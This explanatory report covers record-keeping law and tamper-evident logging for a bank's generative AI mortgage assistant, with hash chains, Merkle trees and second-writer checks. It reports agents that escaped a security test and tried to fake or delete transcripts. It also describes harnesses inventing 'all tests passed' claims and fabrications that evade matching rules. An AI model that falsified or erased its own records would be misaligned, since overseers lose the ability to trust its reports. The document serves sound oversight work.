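For a bank, the more demanding record-keeping rules often predate the AI Act and do not mention AI. The EU's Mortgage Credit Directive requires lenders to document the information they base a creditworthiness assessment on. It also treats a personal recommendation of a mortgage as advice, and requires the lender to give the customer a lasting record of it. If the assistant's unsuitable recommendation was advice in the legal sense, the bank owed the customer a record of it, even if the AI Act never requires a log of the conversation.

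Data protection law also applies, since customers tell the assistant about their income and savings. The bank must be able to show that it handles this data lawfully. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The assistant's estimate could likewise count as an automated decision if loan officers simply follow it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires the bank to record technology-related incidents and keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, which would normally include the contract for the model.

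In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires securities brokers to keep copies of their business communications, with no exception for messages that a chatbot wrote. Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination, requires lenders to keep applications and the information they used to evaluate them.

### American AI laws

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, and the best-known state laws mostly do not cover a bank's chatbot. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New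 York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027. A bank that only rents a model has no duties under either law, but it can read what its supplier publishes.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations to meet a person's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, must report annually to the state. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it does not cover the mortgage assistant.

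Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 law covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions on lending, jobs or housing, and required deployers to carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026 and then took up a replacement, so a lender there should use the current statute rather than descriptions of the 2024 law.

It is also uncertain whether federal law will pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless Congress overrides the law or a court blocks it.

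### China and South Korea

China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, require services that generate content to add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a label that people can see or hear. A provider may leave out the visible or audible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the content. The provider must then log who received the content and keep that log for at least six months. The European marking duty has no such logging rule.

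South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and must label its output. The law also has a "high-impact" class that includes loan screening and is similar to the EU's high-risk class. Companies that offer high-impact systems must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and keep documents showing that they did so. The EU's duties for credit systems will begin almost two years after South Korea's, although the South Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

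### The main laws compared

| Law | Who it binds | What they must record, test or report | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules, including Article 12 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs, risk management, testing, technical documentation | Not yet: December 2, 2027 (Annex III uses); August 2, 2028 (Annex I products) |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitoring after release, reports of serious incidents | Formally August 2, 2026; probably no effect until the high-risk rules start |
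| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers of chatbots, content generators and some biometric systems | Notices, machine-readable marks and labels; no log | August 2, 2026; marking by older systems, December 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Documentation and training summary; for systemic risk, also evaluations and incident reports | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026; older models from August 2, 2027 |
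| EU Mortgage Credit Directive | Mortgage lenders and intermediaries | Basis of creditworthiness assessments, record of any recommendation | March 2016 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks and other financial firms | Technology-related incidents, register of supplier contracts | January 17, 2025 |
| US SEC Rule 17a-4 and Regulation B | Securities brokers; lenders | Business communications; credit applications and the information used to evaluate them | Long before generative AI |
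| California SB 53 | Frontier model developers | Safety framework (large developers), model reports, critical incidents | January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Procedure for suicidal users, annual report | January 1, 2026; reports from July 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier model developers | Safety framework, safety incidents | Not yet: January 1, 2027 |
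| Colorado AI law of 2024 | Developers and deployers of AI used in major decisions | Impact assessments, under the 2024 text | Start postponed to June 30, 2026; legislators then took up a replacement |
| China's labelling rules | Services that generate or distribute AI content | Visible and hidden labels; log of unlabelled content supplied on request | September 1, 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that develop AI or offer products using it | Notices and labels; for high-impact systems, documents on safety measures | January 22, 2026 |

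## What a log of a generative AI system records

The AI Act largely leaves open which events to log, so engineers often decide, and they tend to record what helps them keep a service fast and cheap. Someone investigating a customer's complaint needs different information.

### One question to the mortgage assistant

On September 3, 2026, the customer in the mortgage case typed into the bank's app: "I take home €2,400 a month and my partner €1,800. I'm buying a €210,000 flat on my own and have €30,000 saved. Which mortgage would suit me?" The table shows a log entry, with invented values, that the bank's software could have written as the assistant processed the question.

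| Step | What the software records | Entry for September 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sends the question | Identifiers for the request, session and customer; time; text | Request 7f31, session 204, customer 553; 14:07:22 (UTC+2); full text of the question |
| Input filter checks it | Filter version and verdict | Version 5: allowed |
| Search finds relevant passages | Document, version and passage | Eligibility rules, version 31, passage 12; product catalogue of September 2, passage 40 |
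| Software prepares the model's input | System prompt version and settings | Version 14; answers up to 600 tokens; temperature at the provider's default |
| Model processes the input | Model name requested, version reported, provider's own request number | Requested "large-latest"; reported "large-2026-06"; number 90c2 |
| Assistant uses a tool | Tool version, arguments and result | Affordability calculator, version 6; monthly income €4,200; highest affordable payment €1,470 |
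| Output filter checks the answer | Filter version and verdict | Version 3: income above €2,500, no referral to staff |
| Customer sees the answer | Text as displayed | "A 25-year mortgage of €180,000 at a fixed 3.5% would suit you. You would pay about €901 a month." |
| Staff respond | Person, action and reason | None |

The compliance team can find a likely cause in this entry within minutes. The assistant added the partner's income to the customer's and sent €4,200 to the calculator, although the customer was buying alone. The calculator caps payments at 35% of income, so for the customer's own income of €2,400 it would have returned €840, which is less than the payments on the recommended mortgage. The bank had set the output filter to refer anyone earning under €2,500 to a member of staff, but the filter used the same wrong figure and let this customer through.

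If the log had recorded only the question and the answer, the team could have seen that the advice was bad but would have had to guess whether the assistant misread the question, the calculator was faulty or the eligibility rules were out of date.

One question usually produces several log entries, and a shared request identifier lets an investigator find them all. For example, an assistant that uses a tool normally calls the model at least twice, once to choose the tool and once to write the answer. When a loan officer later reviews the case, the system records the officer's verdict as a new entry with the same identifier and leaves the earlier entries unchanged.

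The bank records two model names because a provider may switch a general name such as "large-latest" to a newer version at any time. It records document versions because documents change too, but the version numbers help only if the bank keeps the old documents. If staff overwrite the eligibility rules with every edit, a log entry citing "version 31, passage 12" refers to text that no longer exists.

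### Telemetry and records that explain an answer

Telemetry consists of measurements that software automatically sends about its own operation, such as response times, costs and errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses an insurance example to show what telemetry leaves out. An insurer's assistant tells a claims officer that some damage is covered, and the insurer later has to find out why it said so. The telemetry shows that the request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens. It doesn't show which policy document the assistant retrieved, whether the model received the exclusion clause, which system prompt was in force or whether anyone reviewed the answer. It also wouldn't show that a retrieved claims note contained an instruction, which the model could have followed as if it came from the insurer.

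Darapaneni and colleagues propose a separate "governance trace" for each request. It contains most of what the mortgage table shows, and some fields that matter more for systems that act on their own:

- every source of instructions the model received, including retrieved text and the results of tools
- whatever the assistant read from or wrote to its memory of earlier conversations
- the permission that allowed each tool call, and whether anyone can reverse its effect

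A record like this can also help distinguish two common failures, a search that misses necessary information and an answer that doesn't use what the search found. Context recall estimates how much of the necessary information the search found, and faithfulness estimates how closely the answer follows the retrieved text. If recall is low, the search probably failed, but if recall is high and faithfulness is low, the model probably didn't use the retrieved text. This rule reached 91% agreement on simulated test questions, though real complaints may well be harder to classify. It probably would not have explained the mortgage error, because the assistant found the right passages but sent the wrong figure to the calculator.

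Even a full trace only partly explains an answer, because it shows what information the model had but not why its parameters turned that information into those particular words.

*AI Trust OS* (2026) describes commercial monitoring platforms, such as LangSmith and Datadog's, that already record the model, the agent that called it, the preceding retrieval steps and whether anything checked the output's quality. Some configurations also store the input and output. The paper argues that organisations can reuse this telemetry as governance records. That seems right for a bank that is just starting, because its engineers may already collect half the fields in the mortgage table.

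*Traccia* (2026) describes an AI governance platform that issues automatic alerts by checking incoming data against limits on spending, retries, duration, tokens and error rates. The mortgage answer could have passed all five checks, because it was quick and cheap and no software failed.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

*Traccia* builds on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools share. OpenTelemetry represents a request as a trace made up of spans. Each span records one operation, with its start time, its end time and the identifier of the operation that triggered it. The mortgage question would produce one trace with spans for the search, the two model calls and the calculator.

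OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the fields standard names so that one company's software can read data from another's. `gen_ai.request.model` holds the name of the model requested, and `gen_ai.response.model` holds the name the provider reported. Other fields hold the temperature, the number of tokens, an identifier for the conversation and the name of any tool used.

In the 2025 version, which the project still described as under development, software following the conventions did not record the text of questions and answers or the arguments of tool calls unless a developer switched this on. This default is sensible, since the text can be long and often contains personal data. But a bank that kept it would have a precise token count for the September 3 question and no record of the €4,200. The conventions also describe technical operations, so the bank would have to add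 its own fields for information such as a manager's approval.

### What the draft logging standards require

Two draft standards approach the problem from the side of risk. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sorts the occasions for logging into three groups:

- Operation. A customer sends a request, the assistant answers it, the software fails, or an input looks unusual or like an attack.
- Automated monitoring. A monitoring program detects unwanted bias, a question outside the assistant's field, or drift, which is a gradual change in how the model performs.
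- Human oversight. A person steps in, for example when a loan officer overrides the assistant's affordability estimate.

A provider does not have to log everything that fits one of these groups. It must consider risk when it decides which events the system should detect, which of them are relevant and which to log. It can also log more often at certain times, such as during a cyberattack. The bank might keep every input the assistant sends to the affordability calculator but record only the number of questions about branch opening hours.

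The provider must justify the criteria behind such choices in its technical documentation and specify what happens if the log runs out of memory. An auditor who thinks the bank logs too little can therefore dispute the documented justification. However, according to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German technology association, lists what the logs must contain under the draft. Most of the items concern errors, including error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The others give context, such as timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. This list suits software that crashes, but a language model more often fails by giving a fluent wrong answer, which has no error code. The bank could record everything on VDE's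 list and still not know which eligibility rules the model had read. It would have to identify the need to log that information through its own risk assessment.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, addresses logging for the AI Act and relies on the international standard for general logging requirements. Its text, in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. The missing referral on September 3 is such an event. Omissions are hard to log because software can detect them only if someone has specified what should have happened.

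The draft also defines traceability for Article 12 by its purpose. The logs must be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed "within the boundaries of its intended purpose". A complaint can require more than this, because a high-risk system could run the approved version, do the kind of task it was built for and still give one person a wrong result. Logs that met the definition might not explain that result.

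The necessary level of traceability depends on the potential harm. The provider answers a table of questions about each hazardous situation, and certain answers add requirements. For example, if the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its source. A second application may fix a wrongly refused loan, but it is much harder to compensate a family that loses its home over an unaffordable mortgage.

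Neither standard appears to be finished yet. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, still listed both as under development in July 2026. The German standards body DIN has a project entry for "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but the year in the title does not prove that the standard has been published. iTeh Standards gives May 30, 2027 as the planned date for the European standard, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III uses.

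The date could still change. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided that AI standards may skip the usual final vote if the public consultation goes well, in which case any comments are deferred to the next edition. Providers that follow a European standard can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the Act only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. For now, a provider can use the drafts as guidance but has to justify its logging on other grounds.

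### An audit trail that includes human decisions

Ojewale and colleagues designed an audit trail that would let the bank connect the September 3 entry with the approval of system prompt version 14. The design has three layers:

- Capture. Small pieces of software called emitters attach to the tools that engineers already use and write an event whenever something relevant happens. A change to the prompt template, for example, produces an event called "ServingConfigChanged".
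- Store. The events go in order into a file or database that accepts additions but no edits. Each event carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, which helps reviewers detect later changes.
- Use. A reviewer can filter the events for one model or deployment, put together a timeline, compare two versions and export an extract. The system can log who exported what.

Every event has the same core fields, whichever tool produced it: an event identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, two hashes and an optional signature. An industry can add its own rules to this core. For example, rules for high-risk systems might require an approval event before any deployment event, and software could then flag every deployment without one.

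The audit trail also records three types of human decision. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider release. At the bank, the head of mortgage products might approve version 14 for app customers only. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control within set limits. For example, the bank might correct a wrong interest rate before testing has finished, under a waiver that expires after 48 hours. An attestation is a statement that someone vouches for, such as that the tests covered self-employed customers. Each entry records the decision's owner, the reasons or statement, and references to supporting documents. An attestation in the log proves only that someone made the statement, so a reviewer still has to check the test results.

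With this trail, an investigator can look for the last configuration change before 14:07 on September 3 and then for the approval that covers it. This method is reliable as long as every customer gets the same version. If the bank was trying version 15 on a tenth of its customers that week, the investigator couldn't tell from the timeline which of two versions handled a request, so each request's own entry should also state the version. The core fields also lack an identifier for individual requests, so the bank would have to put one in the free-form details and make sure every team wrote it the same way.

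The researchers wrote a small open-source Python library to show that the design is practical. It records events from model training, registers datasets and logs web requests. Compliance staff can enter decisions through a command-line tool, and a checking function goes through the hashes and reports the first mismatch. Engineers can connect these parts to common tools with little code.

Ojewale and colleagues show much less about whether the trail would help an investigation. For each web request, the library stores hashes of the request and response, the time taken and, optionally, a short preview. The bank could use the hash to check a copy of the mortgage answer kept elsewhere, but could not recover the answer from the hash. The researchers call the added load modest but report no measurements. They did not try the library in a working organisation or ask auditors to resolve a case with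 it, and they leave it to future research to determine whether an audit trail changes how people behave. They expect large systems to produce millions of records, far more than anyone could read without good search tools.

The three designs complement one another more than they compete:

| | OpenTelemetry conventions (2025) | Governance trace | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one record describes | A technical operation, such as a model call | A request and its answer | An event in the system's life, such as a release or an approval |
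| Text of questions and answers | Off by default | Hashes; full text for important or disputed answers | Hashes and an optional preview in the prototype |
| Human decisions | Fields that the bank adds itself | A reviewer's decision on one answer | Approvals, waivers and attestations |
| What the bank could learn about September 3 | How long each step took and which model the provider reported | What the model had read before it answered | Who approved version 14, and for whom |

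### Where logging breaks down

The bank can log only the model version that its provider reports, so its entries would not show an unannounced change of the kind Chauvin's team looked for. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of questions through the system on a schedule, since an unannounced update can alter the answers without affecting the figures for speed and cost. The bank would then know roughly when the assistant's behaviour changed, but not what the provider had done. The provider's request number is useful for finding that out if the contract obliges the provider to look it up.

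Sampling causes another kind of gap, because many monitoring systems keep only some of their traces to save money. If the bank keeps one in ten at random, the entry behind any given complaint has a 90% chance of being missing. The loss can be worse when several services sample separately. If the chat window, the search and the calculator each independently keep a tenth of their records, the chance of having all three for one question is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. Engineers can avoid this added loss by applying the first service's sampling choice to all the others.

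Some systems keep records of every slow or failed request and a sample of the rest. This helps find software faults, but the September 3 answer was neither slow nor a technical failure, so such a system would probably have discarded its record. A sample is enough to estimate average response times, but it may not include the particular answer that someone complains about. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore allow sampling for telemetry but want a complete governance trace for every request whose output might become a record, by which they mean output that someone stores, sends or relies on.

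A company and its AI provider can also both record a request without anyone being able to match the two records. If the bank numbers a request 7f31 and the provider numbers it 90c2, an investigator has to match the records by time unless one company has stored the other's number. Matching by time is unreliable when many requests arrive in the same second. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies exchange signed pointers. A provider would publish a reference to an event in its own log with a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash. A reviewer could then confirm that the two records refer to the same request without reading the provider's confidential data. Both companies would have to take part, and the provider gains little unless its customers insist.

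AI agents make the problem harder because they pass work to one another. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) observes that permission-checking software usually keeps only the most recent caller in a chain of delegation. If the mortgage assistant sent an appointment request to a booking agent, which passed it to a calendar agent, the calendar's log might name only the booking agent, without connecting the appointment to the customer. Tallam proposes checking and recording the whole chain. A trial implementation could reconstruct its evidence every time, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design on live agents.

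A complete entry lets the bank reconstruct the September 3 request, but not necessarily reproduce the answer. If the bank resends the same question, passages, system prompt and settings, the model may leave out the partner's income this time. A correct answer in October would not show that the log was wrong or that the customer had misremembered.

If the assistant added the partner's income in 6 of 200 repeat runs, the bank would have a rough error rate of 3% for this question, assuming the model had not changed. To find other customers who had received bad advice, the bank would still have to search the stored tool calls for conversations in which the income sent to the calculator was higher than the income the customer had given as their own.

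## How a reviewer can tell whether a log is unaltered and complete

The log entry for September 3 shows that the mortgage assistant sent an income of €4,200 to the affordability calculator. Before relying on that figure, a supervisor needs to know whether the entry has changed since the software wrote it. If the bank argues that such mistakes were rare, the supervisor also needs to know whether the log holds every conversation. Cryptography can show whether anyone changed an entry, but a reviewer needs a record that somebody else kept to detect that the software never wrote one.

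AI agents, like bank staff and intruders, might alter a log. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's models got out of an internal security test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete transcripts of their actions.

### Hashes and hash chains

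The hashes in an audit trail come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any size into a value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common function that NIST still approves, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a year of conversations. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a reviewer who kept a file's old hash can tell whether the file has changed by hashing it again.

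Two log entries reliably produce the same hash only if they are identical down to the last byte. If one program writes the time before the customer number and another writes it after, the hashes differ even though the entries mean the same thing. Brömme therefore recommends setting a fixed field order, character encoding and timestamp format before hashing anything.

A hash chain links the entries of a log by including the previous hash in each new one:

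$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_{i-1}$ is the hash stored with the previous entry. Each hash therefore depends on all the earlier entries.

Real hashes take too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function. Starting from a previous hash of 0, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The entries are three amounts from September 3: the income sent to the calculator, the highest affordable payment and the monthly payment the assistant quoted.

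| Entry | Amount | Original hash | Hash if the income were €2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4,200 | 4,200 → 200 | 2,400 → 400 |
| 2 | €1,470 | 7 × 200 + 1,470 = 2,870 → 870 | 7 × 400 + 1,470 = 4,270 → 270 |
| 3 | €901 | 7 × 870 + 901 = 6,991 → 991 | 7 × 270 + 901 = 2,791 → 791 |

Suppose an employee changes the income to €2,400 to hide the assistant's mistake but leaves the hashes alone. A reviewer who recalculates the first hash gets 400, sees that the log has 200 and knows that something changed. If the employee also replaces 200 with 400, the mismatch moves to the next entry, where the reviewer gets 270 and the log has 870.

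The toy function is easy to cheat, since an income of €3,200 would also give 200. With SHA-256, the employee could not find another income that gives the same output.

### Why another party has to hold a checkpoint

The employee can still hide the change by replacing all three hashes with 400, 270 and 791. The chain is then consistent again, and a reviewer who has only the log can't tell that it once ended in 991. Calculating the hashes requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can do this, and a computer can rehash a long log quickly. Deleting the end of the log, such as entry 3, is even easier because the remaining hashes are still consistent.

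In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested their logging software for AI agents by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because there was no later entry to check it against.

To make such changes detectable, the bank gives another party a checkpoint, which records the number of entries in the log and the latest hash. A supervisor holding the checkpoint "3 entries, 991" would notice both the rewritten chain, which ends in 791, and the shortened one, which has two entries. The supervisor does not need to store or even see the conversations.

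A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If the bank sends one every hour, the employee has up to an hour to rewrite new entries without contradicting anything the supervisor holds. More frequent checkpoints shorten that period. They don't help if an entry was false when the software wrote it, because the checkpoint then preserves the false version.

### Signatures

A digital signature is made with a secret key and shows that the key's holder approved a particular piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the bank signs each checkpoint, it can't later claim that the supervisor made up the number 991.

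A bank that holds the signing key can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original, so its signature is only limited evidence that the log is unaltered. An intruder who takes over the server may be able to use the key too. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit in their own design, which can protect entries written before a break-in but can't guarantee that later ones are true. A signature from the model's provider on each answer would be more useful to a reviewer, because the bank could not produce it.

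### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward for checking a single conversation. To connect entry 500 with a checkpoint at entry 1,000,000, a reviewer has to rehash every entry in between, and so sees many other customers' data.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D, the root combines the hash for A and B with the hash for C and D. To show that C is in the log, the bank supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The reviewer calculates the root from these and compares it with the one in the checkpoint.

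Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or $20 \times 32 = 640$ bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) tested software that records what AI agents do on a personal computer. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof contained 14 hashes and took up 448 bytes. Producing it took about 19 milliseconds because the software loaded every stored hash first, which also made a test with 100,000 entries impractical.

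The same structure allows a consistency proof, which shows that today's log begins with yesterday's entries, unchanged. A supervisor can use the proof to confirm that the bank has only added entries since the last checkpoint.

The bank could also show one version of its log to the supervisor and another to an independent auditor. Both versions would pass every internal check, and the two reviewers would discover the difference only if they compared roots. Zhang concedes that someone with full control of the computer could stop the recorder, change the database and rebuild the tree. A Merkle tree therefore needs a root held elsewhere, just as a simple chain needs a checkpoint.

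### What the protection costs

Making a log tamper-evident adds little time compared with the time a language model takes to answer. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, ordinary logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and used 272 bytes per event. The full system, with a hash chain, Merkle trees and signed checkpoints, took 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes. It therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper's abstract presents the totals as the added amounts. Most of the extra storage came from recording more about each event. Closing a batch of 100 events took longer, around 30 milliseconds, but the software could do this in the background. These figures come mainly from simulated workloads on one computer.

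Zhang's software took up to about 1.3 milliseconds per action, including permission checks and database writes, and handled roughly 400 actions a second. That is more than enough for one person's agents, but a large bank might need to split the work across several logs.

If the bank and its reviewers can't agree on who should hold the checkpoints, the bank can publish them on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. This is called public anchoring. Anyone who has a log entry and its Merkle proof can then check the entry against the published root, even if the bank has gone out of business. In the tests, anchoring also exposed every attempt to pass off a second version of the log.

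Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost \$6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain and \$2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices. Larger batches cost less but leave entries unprotected for longer. At one event per second, batches of 10 would leave entries unprotected for 10 seconds and cost about \$23 on the cheaper network, while batches of 1,000 would leave them unprotected for about 17 minutes and cost 23 cents.

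A bank with a regular supervisor can deposit checkpoints with that supervisor or with a timestamping service that both sides trust, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain. The bank still has to keep the log itself.

### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

A log is unaltered if its entries have not changed since the software wrote them, and complete if it holds every event it was supposed to record. If a fault had stopped the bank's software from recording the September 3 conversation, the hash chain would link the conversation before it directly to the one after, without a break, and the supervisor's checkpoint would still match.

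Information-security standards commonly use "integrity" to mean both accuracy and completeness, but a valid hash chain shows only that entries have not changed. A bank that shows an auditor a valid chain has therefore met only part of such a definition.

Financial auditors have long tested whether recorded events really happened (occurrence) separately from whether every event was recorded (completeness), as Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A hash chain establishes neither occurrence nor completeness. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not try to guarantee completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record to protect. Zhang's recorder checks the format of a result that an agent submits but not whether the result is real.

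Numbering events consecutively can expose some gaps in a log. If the log jumps from 41 to 43, a reviewer knows that number 42 is missing. But the numbers must come from something that the recorded system can't control, or the system could skip an event and give its number to the next one. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), independent components number and record events at five points: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory and the delegation of tasks. If an agent communicated through some other channel, the event would not be numbered, so its absence would leave no gap.

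### False records with valid hash chains

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, provides the most direct evidence. Its title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did. In a coding agent, a program called a harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually also records what happened. The bank's own software does this job for the mortgage assistant.

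The researchers had an AI model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and quote the code behind each verdict. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that the framework itself wrote, in one case with a checksum, which is a fingerprint of the log. A model from another company also found no framework that qualified, and gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16. People did not check this particular finding, and the survey left out products whose source code is not public.

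To test what a hash chain adds, the researchers attached one to the record of aider, a coding tool, and then made the tool write false records. In 14 runs, the tool left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that all the software tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false records after the tool wrote them.

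Records also lose information when nobody alters them. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Among 365 unaltered records from five tools, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reviewer could not have identified these records by reading them, because they looked orderly and complete.

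### How often readers notice an alteration

A careful reader might still spot an alteration from context. To test this, the researchers removed, changed or invented one item in each of 115 records. They gave the altered copies and the originals to three AI models and a panel of 20 people, who saw one record at a time.

| Reader | Altered copies judged altered | Originals judged altered |
|---|---|---|
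| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it tended to flag logs whether or not they had been altered. These rates apply to careful alterations. The researchers refined their method until a Claude model shown both versions side by side could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing.

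Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of those with a missing reply (8 of 14). Both did much better with the invented paragraph, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11.

The same models identified what had gone wrong in a run in 74% to 91% of cases when they had the record, compared with 17% or less when they had only the finished code. But they overestimated how well the record supported their answers. Claude classed 87% of the passages it cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, while the share was 69% according to a mechanical check. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%. A bank that asks an AI model to review its logs may therefore get a plausible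 diagnosis that overstates how well the logs support it.

### How a second writer exposes gaps and inventions

A second writer is a component or party outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed one at each of two points that a harness can't avoid if it is to do anything useful. A relay between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. Monitoring software around the harness logged each program that started, whether it reported success or failure, and each file that changed.

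The researchers then used short programs to compare the two records. Text in the outside record that was missing from the harness's record counted as an omission, and text that appeared only in the harness's record counted as an invention or a changed passage. The programs exempted text that a harness legitimately adds itself, such as an error message.

This comparison exposed all 28 false aider records. The table shows the later tests, in which the software received one record at a time, as an auditor would.

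| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged for invented or changed text |
|---|---|---|
| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| Three formats, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more formats, with the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The test on 84 runs is the most convincing because the researchers could not adjust the rules to suit the results. In the test on 115 records, they wrote some exemptions after seeing the records, so the single false alarm makes the method look more accurate than it is. The comparison also found real tool calls missing from 15 of the 84 unaltered records because SWE-agent had dropped them.

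The researchers next gave an AI model the matching rules and asked it to insert fabrications that the rules would miss. The rules caught all 65 attempts that used new wording but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A stricter rule, added halfway through the experiment, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one tool.

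A harness can also send the same false result to both the model and the log. In 11 runs, the researchers' software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log of model traffic. The monitoring software had separately recorded that the test program reported failure, which exposed the change every time. The monitoring software raised no alarm in 14 runs where the results were not altered.

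The relay added only about a millisecond or less to each model call. The outside record needs 1.08 times as much storage as the original, although the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because it saved some files more than once.

The results come from five coding tools and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, so they may not apply to a customer chat or an agent that works for days. The comparison doesn't check the prompts that a harness writes. It also misses changes to the wording of a run's last tool result, because that result never goes back to the model. It depends on the honesty of the operator, who runs both the harness and the monitoring.

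The model provider's records can help check that assumption. In the 84 runs with fixed rules, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the outside record exactly. An operator could not have changed those copies. For the two tools they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

### A second writer for the mortgage assistant

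The bank could route every request to the model through a gateway, a server that forwards messages and keeps its own log. A different team should run it, and the assistant's software should have no permission to write to that log. For September 3, the gateway's log would show that the model's request to the calculator contained €4,200, so a reviewer could check that figure without relying on the assistant's log.

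The best place to record an action in the outside world is where it takes effect. In Zhao's example, an agent sends documents by email, and the company's mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, records the recipient and a hash of the attachment. At the bank, the appointment system could similarly record the bookings that the assistant makes.

A reviewer would match the gateway's entries with the assistant's log by request identifier, and then look into whatever doesn't fit:

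| What the reviewer finds | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Both records hold the request with the same text | The two accounts agree |
| Only the gateway holds the request | The assistant's log left it out |
| Only the assistant's log holds the request | Someone invented it, or the request took another route |
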